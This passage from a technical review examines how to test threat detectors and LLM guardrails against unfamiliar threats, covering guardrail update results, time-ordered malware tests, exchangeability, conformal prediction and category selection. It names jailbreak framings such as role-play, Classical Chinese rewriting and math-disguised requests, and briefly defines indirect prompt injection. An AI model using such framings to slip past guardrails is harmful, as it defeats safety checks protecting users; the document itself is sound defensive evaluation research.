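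A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. From April to June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on an attack in a language for which the models wrote poor training data. Ming and colleagues report detailed results for six of the threats, listed in the order the guardrail learned them.

| Threat | F1 just before its update | F1 just after | F1 after the sixth update |
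|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese rewriting | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| False claims about territory | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play framing | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Requests disguised as mathematics | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

The updates barely reduced performance on older threats. The score on each threat never fell more than 1.5 points below its level when the guardrail first learned that threat. Of six general safety benchmark scores, five ended higher than they began and one ended 0.2 points lower, having been 3.2 points down after the fourth update. Sangfor has to retrain the guardrail on all the retained data at every update to keep performance this stable.

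An update aimed at one threat usually raised the scores for other threats much less than the score for its own. The gambling score rose from 52 to 60 over three updates aimed at other threats, then to 99 after the update aimed at gambling. This supports the view that a few examples of the actual threat help more than broader training on other threats. But Ming and colleagues built the test sets around cases that the deployed guardrail had got wrong, which probably lowers the scores before each update.

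Their results also show that a detection rate alone can overstate how well a guardrail handles something unfamiliar. The original version flagged 97% of harmful role-play requests but also 67% of harmless ones. After the role-play update, the figures were 98% and 2%. A held-out test that reported only detection would have shown almost no room for improvement.

### Noticing the threat in time

The main objection to relying on adaptation is that it starts only after someone notices the threat. Sangfor's 16 to 24 hours are counted from when staff start confirming a threat, and Ming and colleagues don't report how long each one had gone unnoticed. Sangfor learned of new categories of harm mainly from customers, such as a bank that reported gambling requests. The system also looks for conversations unlike its training data, but it alerts staff only after at least 30 similar ones have accumulated.

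Automatic detection of new threats can fail completely. Ming and colleagues compared their system with AdaptiveGuard, which retrains when inputs look unlike its training data. AdaptiveGuard never reacted to the false claims about territory or the dangerous safety advice, because both read like ordinary text. Its F1 scores stayed at 19 on the false claims and 70 on the safety advice.

Even a very fast update is too late if the first successful attack is catastrophic. In the invented comparison above, Guardrail B let fewer requests through in total, but it would let the first one through 80% of the time, against 40% for Guardrail A. If one success could cause a disaster, A would be the better choice. Peng and colleagues accept that rapid response alone may not be enough when a single output can cause great harm, and Barth and colleagues exclude such attacks by assumption. For these threats,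 builders still need the kind of forecast that a held-out category test tries to provide.

Tests of adaptation also tend to use known categories as stand-ins for unknown ones. Peng and colleagues used published jailbreaks, and Bendale and Boult used familiar ImageNet classes. If a known category cannot show how detectable a future threat will be, it probably cannot show how many examples a system will need to learn that threat. Ming and colleagues came closer to a real test because they took their threats from live traffic. But those threats included role-play, one of the oldest jailbreak techniques, and the six threats with detailed results do not include the one that defeated the system.

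These guardrail experiments also do not measure how attackers respond to an update, although that response is a large part of the case for testing adaptation. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who knew the method might design new strategies to get around it. Researchers have also replayed real attacks in the order they arrived, retraining a detector each week on timestamped jailbreaks. This at least removes the need to choose a stand-in for future attacks.

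## The case for testing on data from a later time

When a test replays attacks in the order they arrived, the attackers determine which unknown threats it includes. Many malware researchers think every forecast should be tested this way, because only later data can stand for the future. A time-ordered split also captures other changes after the cut-off date, including new versions of old threats and new kinds of harmless software. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a guide for security researchers, says to use a time-ordered split for any claim about future performance.

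### Three rules for a fair test

In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) asked why published detectors of Android malware had F1 scores as high as 0.99 when the problem was plainly unsolved. They blamed the tests and proposed three rules for testing.

Every training sample must be older than every test sample. Under a random split, the detector has usually trained on close relatives of the test malware, but in real use it will also encounter families that did not exist during training.

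Harmless and malicious samples must come from the same period. If the malware dates from 2013 and the harmless apps from 2016, a detector can score well just by telling old apps from new ones, for example by looking for Android functions introduced in between.

The share of malware in the test must be realistic. Suppose a detector catches 90% of malware and wrongly flags 1% of harmless files. In a test with 100 files of each kind, 99% of its alarms are correct and its F1 score is 0.94. With 5,500 harmless files for the same 100 malicious ones, only 62% of its alarms are correct and its F1 score is 0.73. That ratio of 55 to 1 is plausible for company computers, according to *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026). For Android apps, Pendlebury and colleagues chose 10% malware, based on estimates from 6% to 18.8%.

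They then tested two well-known detectors on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. Drebin checks an app's files for thousands of simple features, and MaMaDroid models which functions in the app call which others. The table gives the detectors' F1 scores, with malware making up 10% of the apps throughout.

| Division of the data | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Harmless and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
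| Training on later apps, testing on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Training on earlier apps, testing on later ones | 0.58 | 0.32 |

When the researchers raised the share of malware to 90% in both training and testing, the time-ordered scores rose to 0.94 and 0.96. An unrealistically high share of malware can therefore hide almost all of the decline.

### Area under time

A single score for two years of test data does not show when a detector began to fail. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore score each month separately and combine the results into a measure called area under time (AUT). For monthly scores *f*₁ to *f*_N:

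AUT = [(*f*₁ + *f*₂)/2 + (*f*₂ + *f*₃)/2 + … + (*f*_N−1 + *f*_N)/2] / (*N* − 1)

AUT averages the F1 scores for each pair of neighbouring months, then averages the results. If detector A scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 over four months, the pairs average 0.85, 0.70 and 0.45, so its AUT is 2.00 / 3, or 0.67. Detector B scores 0.7 every month and has an AUT of 0.70. B is better over the four months, but a builder who can retrain every two months might prefer A, which scores higher in the first two.

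Something similar happened with the real detectors. A random split suggested that Drebin and a neural network using the same features were about equally good. Drebin did better in the first few months, but the network had the higher AUT over two years, at 0.64 against 0.58.

AUT can also measure how much updating a detector helps. Pendlebury and colleagues simulated analysts labelling the 1% of each month's apps that Drebin was least sure about, then retraining it. This raised Drebin's AUT from 0.58 to 0.71. Labelling every app raised it to 0.82.

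### Training on the future

A held-out category test usually breaks the rule that training data must be older than test data, because the tester removes one family and trains on all the others, whenever they appeared. For example, Godfather, an Android trojan that targets banking apps, descends from Cerberus, another such trojan. The two are similar enough that one automatic labelling tool mistook 145 Godfather samples for Cerberus, according to *AndroTruth* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of 8,172 malware samples labelled from experts' reports. If a tester withholds Cerberus but keeps Godfather, the detector learns from a descendant of the withheld threat, which defenders could not do when Cerberus was new.

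Once a jailbreak or a type of fraud succeeds, other people copy it. When a test withholds the original category, the copies may stay in the training data under another name. The test then probably overstates how well the detector would have done when the threat first appeared, before anyone had copied it.

Drebin's F1 score was 0.76 when it trained on apps newer than the test apps and 0.58 when it trained on older ones. The two tests used different apps, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much later training data can help. Pendlebury and colleagues expect high scores on past malware because the training data are likely to contain variants of it.

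Putting each category's own examples in time order still lets a detector train on categories that began after the withheld one. When *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* split each family of network attacks by date in this way, mean detection of withheld families fell by 3 to 8 percentage points, depending on the detector.

### How far scores fall

Hossain, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Better Call Graphs*, collected 10,057 Android apps from 2017 to 2025 and mapped which functions in each app call which others. They tried five sets of features based on these maps and on other properties of the apps. Average accuracy fell from 74.93% under a random split to 56.36% under a time-ordered one.

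The task was to classify apps rather than detect new families. The models sorted apps into 26 classes, one for harmless apps and the rest for types of malware such as adware and trojans. Mistaking a trojan for adware counted as an error, although a detector that made this mistake would still have raised an alarm.

The age of the training data may also explain only part of the drop. Hossain and colleagues split the dataset into an older and a newer half, then trained and tested models on a random split of each. Average accuracy was 88.80% on the older half and 62.84% on the newer half, even though the models had trained on apps from the same period. Harmless apps made up 84.9% of the older test set and 32.7% of the newer one, which probably made the newer one harder.

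*Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) reports a larger drop on a different classification task, in which a neural network identifies a file's malware family from an image of its bytes. Accuracy fell from 45.37% under random splits to 20.62% under a time-ordered split. But about 18% of the test images in the random splits had a near-duplicate in the training data, compared with 2.3% in the time-ordered split. Some of the drop therefore comes from removing near-copies, which a tester could do without using dates.

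Ordinary data also changes over time. *SEROA* (2026) tested three models that identify which kind of online service produced a stretch of encrypted traffic. Their F1 scores, averaged over the services, fell from above 90% under a random split to about 75% under a time-ordered one, even though no attackers were involved. A held-out category test that splits its harmless traffic at random will miss this kind of change, which could cause more false alarms.

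Windows malware seems to change more slowly than Android malware. In *AsmRAG* (2026), the F1 score of a standard Windows classifier fell from 0.948 in the first part of the test period to 0.905 in the last, about 18 months after the training cut-off. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in an extended version of *TESSERACT*, also found less drift in Windows and PDF malware than in Android malware. Because drift varies by malware type, no standard correction would turn a random-split score into a forecast.

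### Late labels and lucky dates

Time-ordered tests need reliable labels for recent data, and those labels take time to become available. Antivirus verdicts on Android apps can take about a year to settle, which is one reason Pendlebury and colleagues ended their dataset in 2016. Bai and colleagues found that 28% of their samples first appeared in a public expert report more than a year after someone had submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products. A test on last month's files may therefore count some undiscovered malware as harmless.

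Waiting before scoring a detector gives the labels time to settle. For *EMBER2024*, a dataset of 3.2 million files, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) checked each file again at least 90 days after its first submission. A builder can also freeze a detector, save the files it scans and score it once their labels settle, although the detector will be months old by then. Training labels can also reflect knowledge from after the training period. The *TESSERACT* rules cover the dates of the samples but not of their labels, so a detector trained on apps from 2014 may benefit from verdicts that antivirus companies reached later.

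The cut-off date can also change the result. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, trained five Android detectors on one year of data and tested them on the next, then repeated this for other years. The table shows the AUT of two of these detectors on one dataset. MalScan, like MaMaDroid, analyses which functions call which.

| Training year and test year | Drebin | MalScan |
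|---|---|---|
| 2014, 2015 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| 2015, 2016 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 2016, 2017 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| 2017, 2018 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Mean | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Standard deviation | 0.06 | 0.16 |

A researcher who ran only the last test would choose MalScan, which did much worse in the other three. Chow and colleagues call this "temporal luck" and recommend reporting the mean and standard deviation of AUT over successive periods. Doing so is much better than relying on one cut-off, though four yearly tests are still a small sample.

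The dates may be wrong. Chow and colleagues warn that attackers can easily change the creation date stored in an Android app, and that newer development tools remove it by default. They recommend using the date when an app appeared on the market instead.

### How much of the later data is new

A test period may contain few new categories. *EMBER2024* has 52 weeks of training data and 12 weeks of test data. Of the 303,000 malicious test files, only 2,709, or 0.9%, come from families with at least ten files in the test set and none in the training set. A classifier could miss all of these files and its overall detection rate would fall by less than one percentage point. The standard classifier caught 94.48% of the malicious test files at a false-positive rate of 1%. Joyce and colleagues attribute its strong results to recognising new versions of familiar families.

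A longer period should bring more new families. *LAMDA* (2025), a dataset built for this kind of test, covers more than a million Android apps and 1,380 malware families between 2013 and 2025. But the share of samples from new families also depends on the cut-off. In *AndroTruth*, with a cut-off at 2020, 79% of the later samples belong to new families, compared with 23% for a cut-off at 2022. A few large families can cause a difference this large. Godfather alone accounts for 1,173 samples, and once the cut-off passes its first appearance, all its later samples count as familiar.

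### Testing only on new categories

A tester can combine the two methods by training on everything before a cut-off date and testing only on categories that first appear after it. The detector then cannot learn from threats that came later, and variants of known families cannot dominate the score.

Joyce and colleagues tested a detector on the 2,709 files from new families and the 303,000 harmless files in their test set. They measured PR AUC, which is roughly the average share of alarms that are correct as the threshold falls and the detector catches more threats. It was 0.90, compared with 0.997 on the full test set, and they conclude that new families are clearly harder to detect. But the size of that gap is misleading, because malware made up half of the full test set and less than 1% of the new-family set. A smaller share of malware lowers PR AUC even if the detector separates malware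 from harmless files equally well.

Another of their tests, which allows a better comparison, used the same harmless files and 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal had flagged at first. Malware made up about 2% of this set, which should have made a high score easier to get, but PR AUC was only 0.57. The classifier found files that had evaded antivirus products harder to detect than files from unfamiliar families. A builder who tested only on new families would have missed this weakness.

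The combined test still depends on late labels, and someone must name the families as well as identify the malware. A family absent from one year of training data may also be an old one that has returned, since companies told Chow and colleagues that they still see old malware circulating years after it first appeared. Repeating the test with several cut-off dates would add new families and show how much the result depends on luck. But a builder can run it only on categories that have already arrived, and must still assume that the next ones will be about as unfamiliar to the detector as those were.

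## What must be true for past categories to predict future ones

Any forecast from known categories assumes that the next one will be about as hard to detect as they were. Statisticians call the precise version of this assumption exchangeability, which means that the order in which categories arrive carries no information. This would be true if someone wrote every category on a card, including those nobody has met yet, and shuffled the cards. Defenders would turn over the first *K* cards, build and test a detector, and then turn over one more. That last card would be no more likely to show a hard category than any of the others.

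Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, give a formal definition for data that come in groups, such as pupils in classrooms. They call the groups *Z*₁ to *Z*_K+1 and require that, for every reordering σ of the numbers 1 to *K* + 1,

(*Z*₁, …, *Z*_K+1) has the same joint distribution as (*Z*_σ(1), …, *Z*_σ(K+1)).

The examples within each group must be exchangeable too. In a held-out category test, each group is a category with all its examples, and group *K* + 1 is the future threat.

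Exchangeability requires the next category to differ from the known categories about as much as they differ, on the whole, from one another. It can hold even if the next category doesn't look like any known one. If some withheld categories were easy to detect and others nearly impossible, the next could be either, with probabilities that match those proportions.

### Why the number of categories matters

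Let *R*_k be the detection rate for category *k* when the tester withholds it. If the rates are exchangeable, they all have the same expected value, so

E[*R*_K+1] = E[(*R*₁ + … + *R*_K) / *K*].

The plain average of the leave-one-category-out scores is then a fair estimate of expected performance on the next category. Each category counts once, however many examples it has.

The precision of that average depends mainly on the number of categories. If each category has *m* test examples, then roughly

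variance of the average = τ²/*K* + σ²/(*Km*).

Here τ² is the variance between the categories' true detection rates, and σ² is the average variance of individual hits and misses within a category, which cannot exceed 0.25. More examples per category shrink only the second term, which is usually negligible once each category has a few hundred examples. After that, only adding more categories will help.

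A simulation by Lee and colleagues illustrates how little extra examples from the same group can add. They calculated prediction intervals for a new group from 50 groups of five observations. One method used all five observations from each group, and another used only one, picked at random. The average widths of the intervals were almost identical, at 3.84 and 3.85, but the method that used less data gave more variable results.

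The number of groups is also central to the theory of learning from many tasks or domains. In *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, Baxter (2011) considers a learner given many tasks, such as telling one handwritten character from all the others, drawn from a fixed probability distribution called an "environment". Baxter proves that if the learner finds features that work well on enough training tasks, they will probably work on new tasks from the same environment.

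For features learned by a neural network, Baxter's proof requires a number of tasks that grows in proportion to *b*, a measure of how complex the possible features are. The number of examples required per task grows with *a* + *b*/*n*, where *n* is the number of tasks and *a* is the number of examples a task would need if the right features were already known. Adding tasks therefore reduces the examples needed from each, but the number of tasks required stays the same however many examples each one has. Baxter also describes an earlier experiment in which a measure of similarity learned from 400 Japanese characters was then used to learn 2,600 others.

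Baxter's learner still gets labelled examples of each new task, which a detector facing an unknown threat does not. *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (2017) comes closer to that situation. Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues wanted to sort the cells in a new patient's blood sample using samples that experts had already sorted for other patients. The learner gets the new patient's cells but none of their labels. Their model, which they credit to Baxter (1997, 2000), assumes that all the patients, including the new one, are independent draws from one population. Under that assumption, they show that the method's average error approaches the best possible as the number of patients and the number of cells per patient both grow.

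A hospital has good reason to think its next patient comes from much the same population as its last hundred, but builders of threat detectors have no such reason to think new categories of threat come from the same pool as old ones. The theorems assume that categories come from one pool, so they provide no evidence that threats do.

### What six families can establish

In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, the random forest's average detection rates for the six withheld families were 0.988, 1.000, 0.481, 0.573, 0.940 and 0.588. The calculation below, which does not come from the study, applies standard formulas to these rates and treats them as independent draws from a bell-shaped distribution.

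| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.570 / 6 | 0.76 |
| Standard deviation | | 0.24 |
| 95% interval for the mean of the whole pool | 0.762 ± 2.571 × 0.2385 / √6 | 0.51 to 1 |
| 95% interval for one new family | 0.762 ± 2.571 × 0.2385 × √(1 + 1/6) | 0.10 to 1 |

The multiplier 2.571 is the standard one for six observations. Both intervals are capped at 1 because a detection rate cannot exceed 1. The last row is the relevant one for a builder who wants to know about the next attack family, and it rules out very few possible detection rates.

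The six test sets contained 14,642 attack flows per run, but they are a small sample of attack types because they cover only six families. The random forest's flow-weighted detection rate was 85.1%. If every flow were an independent draw from the pool of future attacks, the 95% margin of error would be only about 0.6 percentage points. The study's intervals are wider, but they reflect reruns on the same six families with different random seeds, so they leave out the uncertainty about which families happened to be in the dataset.

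The calculation is approximate because scores that bunch up near 1 do not follow a bell curve and the six rates are not independent. Any two detectors shared their harmless traffic and four of their five training families. Each rate is also an average of five runs, but an operator deploys a single detector, whose results would vary more. For XGBoost, the same formulas give a mean of 0.40, an interval of 0 to 0.88 for that mean, and an interval for one new family that covers every possible rate.

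If the standard deviation stayed at 0.24, estimating the mean to within 10 points would take about 25 families, and to within 5 points about 90. The forecast for a single new family would improve much less, because some families are much harder to detect than others. Its margin would be about 47 points even with an unlimited number of known families.

### The chance of a new low

A simpler argument avoids the bell curve altogether. If *K* + 1 scores are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be the lowest. The next category will therefore score below all *K* known ones with a probability of at most

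1 / (*K* + 1).

Ties can only reduce this probability. With six families it is 1/7, so the random forest has at most about a 14% chance of catching less than 48.1% of the next family. Lowering the probability to 5% takes 19 categories.

A builder with many categories can ignore a few of the worst scores, since the next category will fall below the *j*-th lowest score with a probability of at most *j*/(*K* + 1). With 99 categories, for example, the fifth-lowest score is a floor that the next category has at most a 5% chance of falling below. The lowest score is useless as a floor if it is zero. This happened in the study of 94 malware families described earlier, where some families scored zero when the task was to label them as new.

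These probabilities describe the whole process of drawing categories, testing them and drawing another, not one particular set of results. If a builder's six known categories all happened to be easy, the lowest score might be 95%. The chance that the next category scores below that could then be far higher than one in seven, and the builder could not tell this from the scores.

Work on conformal prediction leads to the same number of categories. Conformal methods turn a model's scores into a set of possible answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate. Lee and colleagues adapt these methods to a group that has not been seen before.

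1. Train a model on some of the groups and reserve *K*₁ others.
2. Score how badly the model's prediction fits each observation in the reserved groups.
3. Give each reserved group a total weight of 1/(*K*₁ + 1), divided equally among its observations.
4. Assign the remaining weight of 1/(*K*₁ + 1) to a score of infinity, as a placeholder for the group that has not arrived.
5. For 95% coverage, use the 95th percentile of these weighted scores as the cut-off.

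With fewer than 19 reserved groups, more than 5% of the weight is at infinity, so the cut-off is infinite and the method can guarantee coverage only by accepting every possible answer. A threat detector's equivalent would be raising an alarm at every input. With 19 groups, the weight at infinity is exactly 5% and the cut-off becomes finite. This guarantee is for one random example from the new group, while the rank argument is about a whole category's detection rate, but both need 19 groups for the same reason.

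Leaving out the placeholder makes the forecast too optimistic. In a simulation with a target of 80% and ten reserved groups of two observations each, intervals calculated without the placeholder contained the new observation 76.6% of the time, compared with 85.5% for intervals calculated with it. With 50 reserved groups of five, the figures were 79.5% and 81.3%. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the method is overcautious when there are few groups because the placeholder takes up so much of the weight. With ten groups and a target of 80%, the method has to use the 88th percentile of the observed scores.

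Mallick and colleagues extend the method to cases where a few observations from the new group are already available, as when defenders have a handful of reports about a new threat. Their guarantee assumes that the number of observations in a group is unrelated to what the group is like. Threat data probably violate this, because attacks that are easy to detect leave more records. Testers also tend to drop small categories, even though a new threat starts out just as small. The network study excluded two more families, infiltration with 36 flows and Heartbleed with 11, because they were too small to evaluate separately.

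### A different detector for each category

The method of Lee and colleagues tests one fixed model on all the reserved groups. Leave-one-category-out instead trains a new detector for each category, and the builder deploys none of them. With *K* known categories, each tested detector trains on *K* − 1 of them, while the deployed one trains on all *K*. The future score would be exactly exchangeable with the others only if every tested detector had also trained on the future category, which is impossible.

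An extra category of training data will usually help, so the average score slightly underestimates the deployed detector's performance. But this is not guaranteed. *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) studies the same problem for single data points. The traditional method, called the jackknife, removes one point at a time, measures the error on it, and uses those errors to put a margin around the final model's predictions. The paper constructs a case in which this margin never contains the true answer, using a learning algorithm that is always less accurate with *n* data points than with *n* − 1.

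The jackknife+, an alternative to the jackknife, bases the interval for a new point on the predictions of all the leave-one-out models instead of the final model's prediction. For a target error rate of α, it guarantees that the interval contains the true value with a probability of at least 1 − 2α. For both methods, this probability is close to 1 − α when training is stable, meaning that removing one point barely changes the model's predictions.

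Lee and colleagues prove the 1 − 2α guarantee for whole groups left out one at a time. To guarantee an error rate of at most 5%, a tester would have to set α at 2.5%, which requires 39 groups instead of 19. Their theorem covers intervals for numerical predictions, so 39 is only a guide for detection rates.

Threat detectors may not be stable enough for the more favourable figure to apply. Removing a category is a much bigger change than removing a data point. In the network study, changing only the random seed moved some detection rates by more than 50 percentage points.

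A builder can avoid the problem by training one detector on some of the categories and testing that same detector on the rest. The rank argument then applies to it directly, provided the test categories and the future one are exchangeable. However, the detector is weaker because it is trained on fewer known threats. A builder with 38 categories who reserved 19 for testing could train on only the other 19.

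### How much scores vary between groups

An ordinary test can badly understate how much a classifier's accuracy varies between groups. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained five kinds of probe to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones, using 168,440 prompts from 29 datasets. Probes are classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. When the researchers withheld one dataset at a time, accuracy varied between datasets with a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.30. They report a standard deviation of 0.01 under ordinary cross-validation, which divides the pooled prompts at random into five parts and tests on each in turn. Elsewhere they give the 0.01 as percentage points of AUROC, so the two figures may not measure the same thing, but the difference is very large either way.

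Some of this variation is in false alarms rather than detection. Thirteen of the datasets contained only harmless prompts, so accuracy on those was the share of prompts that a probe did not flag. David and colleagues also kept the alarm threshold fixed. On one dataset of harmless conversations about using software tools, all five probes flagged at least 97% of the prompts.

Across the nine datasets that contained only malicious prompts, the standard deviation calculated from the published detection rates was between 20 and 35 percentage points, depending on the probe. The simplest probe caught 96% of the prompts in AdvBench and 43% of those in HarmBench, although both are collections of harmful requests. Another probe caught 99% and 68%, respectively.

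A withheld dataset differs from a withheld category, and some of the variation between datasets must come from formatting and source. Still, the same arithmetic applies to any kind of group. With a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.30, an equally weighted average over 29 datasets has a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Treating the 168,440 prompts as independent would give a margin of about 0.2 points.

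David and colleagues weight their average accuracy by dataset size because the smallest dataset has only 25 prompts and gives a noisy score. Their average therefore estimates accuracy on a random prompt from this collection. Estimating accuracy on the next dataset would require weighting all 29 datasets equally.

### How often a new category will appear

A poor detection rate on new categories does little damage if new categories hardly ever appear. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on the problem of estimating how often they will at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). The Good-Turing estimate is

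probability that the next example belongs to an unseen category ≈ *N*₁ / *n*,

where *n* is the number of examples recorded so far and *N*₁ is the number of categories recorded exactly once. Suppose a company has logged 2,000 malware incidents from 150 families, and 60 of those families appear only once. The estimated chance that the next incident comes from a new family is 60/2,000, or 3%.

The formula is itself a kind of held-out test. Removing one incident from the log removes its family only if that incident was the family's sole example, which is true of 60 of the 2,000 incidents. If the order of incidents carries no information, the next incident has about the same chance, 3%, of belonging to a family that isn't in the log.

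*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimate's worst-case mean squared error is between 0.6080/*n* and 0.6179/*n*. With 2,000 incidents, the typical error can be up to about 1.8 percentage points, which is large next to an estimate of 3%. Very small probabilities are especially hard to estimate. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) points out that, without some assumption about how common the different categories are, no estimator can reliably get the ratio of the estimate to the true probability right, even with an enormous sample.

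The company could multiply the two estimates. If 3% of incidents come from new families and its detector misses 24% of the attacks in an average new family, about 7 in every 1,000 incidents will be missed attacks from new families. This assumes that a family's size is unrelated to how hard it is to detect. It also assumes that the log is complete. If some families go entirely unnoticed, the estimate will be too low, because they have no entries in the log and so cannot add to the count of families seen once.

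### When the next category is not a random draw

Defenders tend to find common and conspicuous threats first, so the order of discovery is not random. Suppose there are 20 categories, and a detector that has not trained on them would catch 90% of the threats in each of ten categories and 30% in each of the other ten. If defenders discovered the categories in random order, the expected catch rate would be 60% for both the known categories and the next one. If they discovered the ten easy categories first, their tests would average 90%, but the detector would catch only 30% of the threats in the eleventh. The bias can also run the other way, because attackers sometimes copy or adapt an existing threat, and the later category may then be easier to catch than the earlier ones were.

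A builder who knows when each category first appeared can partly check whether the categories are exchangeable by listing their scores in date order. If they are, the scores should show no trend. With six categories, only one of the 720 possible orders is a steady fall from first to last, so seeing one would be strong evidence against exchangeability. A weaker trend would be hard to distinguish from chance with so few categories. Even a long record without a trend can't show that the next category will follow the same pattern.

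New technology changes the pool of possible threats. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email for an AI system to read and follow. This attack became possible only once language models started acting on such text, so no earlier sample of threats could have included it. Statisticians have adapted conformal methods to some kinds of change, including covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. Those methods need information about the new inputs, which builders do not have for a threat that does not exist yet.

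Opponents who choose their methods also break exchangeability, because the next category is whichever one works best for them. Based on the random forest's six detection rates, an attacker who picked one of the six families at random would face an average detection rate of 76%. That average falls to 62% for an attacker who can try two random families and keep the one detected less often, to 55% with three families, and to 48% with all six. Testing more families would make the 76% more precise, but no closer to the rate faced by an attacker who can choose.

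## How the choice of categories sets the score

Attackers can lower a detector's average score by choosing their methods, and testers also affect it when they decide how to divide the threats into categories, which categories to withhold, and which to leave in the training data. These decisions can turn a nearly perfect score into a poor one, even with the same detector and the same collection of threats.

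### One malware detector, three scores

In *Small Effect Sizes in Malware Detection?*, Patel, Lu and colleagues (2023) deliberately adjusted the difficulty of a held-out category test. Antivirus companies care about improvements as small as 0.1 percentage points because their products run on hundreds of millions of machines. University researchers usually have only tens of thousands of files, too few to measure differences that small between detectors that all score close to 100%. Patel and colleagues wanted harder tests, on which a better detector would show a larger gain.

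The researchers took 10,000 files from each of 184 of the most common families in VirusShare, a public malware collection. For each family, they trained a separate detector on 8,000 of its files and 8,000 harmless ones, using MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes. They then tested each detector on all 184 families, which produced a 184-by-184 table of detection rates.

Some rows of the table showed poor results almost all the way across, because training on those families did little to help the detector catch any other malware. Results were also poor almost all the way down some columns, because the detector missed the family in that column after training on nearly any other. The researchers got an almost identical table with XGBoost, which used a different description of each file, so the pattern reflected something about the families and not just one detector.

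Patel and colleagues then searched the table for sets of families that would make a test easy, medium or hard.

1. Pick a target detection rate: 90% for easy, 50% for medium or 25% for hard.
2. Find every pair of a training family and a test family whose detection rate in the table is within 5 percentage points of the target.
3. Draw these pairs at random. Keep a pair only if its families are not already in use and every chosen training family detects every chosen test family at close to the target rate.
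4. Stop at ten training families and ten test families. If the search gets stuck, widen the tolerance by 5 points and continue.

They built ten such splits at each level, with no family in both the training and test sets of a split, and ran four detectors on them.

| Detector | Ordinary split | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 99.64% | 99.08% | 90.80% | 72.80% |
| Counts of six-byte sequences | 94.87% | 79.48% | 66.06% | 58.52% |
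| MalConvGCT, an extension of MalConv | 93.29% | 83.43% | 61.51% | 33.49% |
| MalConv | 91.14% | 85.88% | 63.81% | 44.73% |

Patel and colleagues describe these scores as accuracy, but they may be detection rates. Two of the hard scores are below 50%, which would be odd for accuracy if half the test files are harmless, as the sizes of the test sets suggest.

XGBoost's error rate was about 30 times as high on the hard splits as on the easy ones. All three of its lower scores come from malware families absent from training, so a researcher could truthfully report any of them as performance on unseen malware. The researchers chose the hard splits using MalConv, a much weaker detector, but those splits still lowered XGBoost's score by 27 points.

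The score depended on the training families as well as the withheld ones. When the researchers trained MalConv on the five families that had best helped it detect other malware, it caught about 70% of malware on average, but its detection rate varied greatly from family to family. As they added more of these families, up to 35, the average fluctuated between 71% and 81% without steadily improving. When they trained it on the ten families that had helped least, MalConv caught nearly all the malware from those ten and almost none from the other 174.

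Leave-one-category-out would train on 183 of these families rather than ten, so its scores would probably vary less. Patel and colleagues also searched for extremes that a tester would rarely hit by chance. But without a table like theirs, a tester cannot tell whether the families in a public dataset make the test easy or hard.

### Counting the unknown classes

Computer-vision researchers usually pick the withheld classes at random. With MNIST, a collection of images of the ten handwritten digits, they treat six digits as known and four as unknown, in five random divisions, as in the CIFAR-10 test described earlier. Some of the 210 possible divisions are probably harder than others. For example, a withheld 9 looks more like a 4 than a withheld 0 does. Random choice prevents researchers from picking a convenient division, but the unknown classes are still all digits.

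To describe how hard such a test is, researchers often report its openness, the measure that Scheirer and colleagues introduced. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2020), in *Class Anchor Clustering*, give it as

openness = 1 − √(2 × *N*_train / (*N*_test + *N*_target)),

where *N*_train is the number of classes in training, *N*_target is the number of known classes the system must recognise in the test, and *N*_test is the number of all classes in the test, known and unknown. With six known digits and four unknown ones, *N*_train and *N*_target are both 6 and *N*_test is 10, so

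openness = 1 − √(12/16) = 1 − 0.866 = 0.134.

Miller and colleagues list this as 13.39%. If the test contained no unknown classes, openness would be zero.

The formula uses only the numbers of classes, so it would give the same result whether the four unknown classes were letters, faces or aircraft. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that visual similarity also affects difficulty. The table compares openness with the AUROCs that Vaze and colleagues obtained from an ordinary, well-trained classifier, which treated an image as unknown when its highest raw output for that image was low.

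| Benchmark | Known classes | Unknown classes | Openness | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 6 | 4 | 13.39% | 0.993 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 6 | 4 | 13.39% | 0.971 |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 6 | 4 | 13.39% | 0.936 |
| CIFAR+10 (vehicles known, animals unknown) | 4 | 10 | 33.33% | 0.979 |
| CIFAR+50 (vehicles known, animals unknown) | 4 | 50 | 62.86% | 0.965 |
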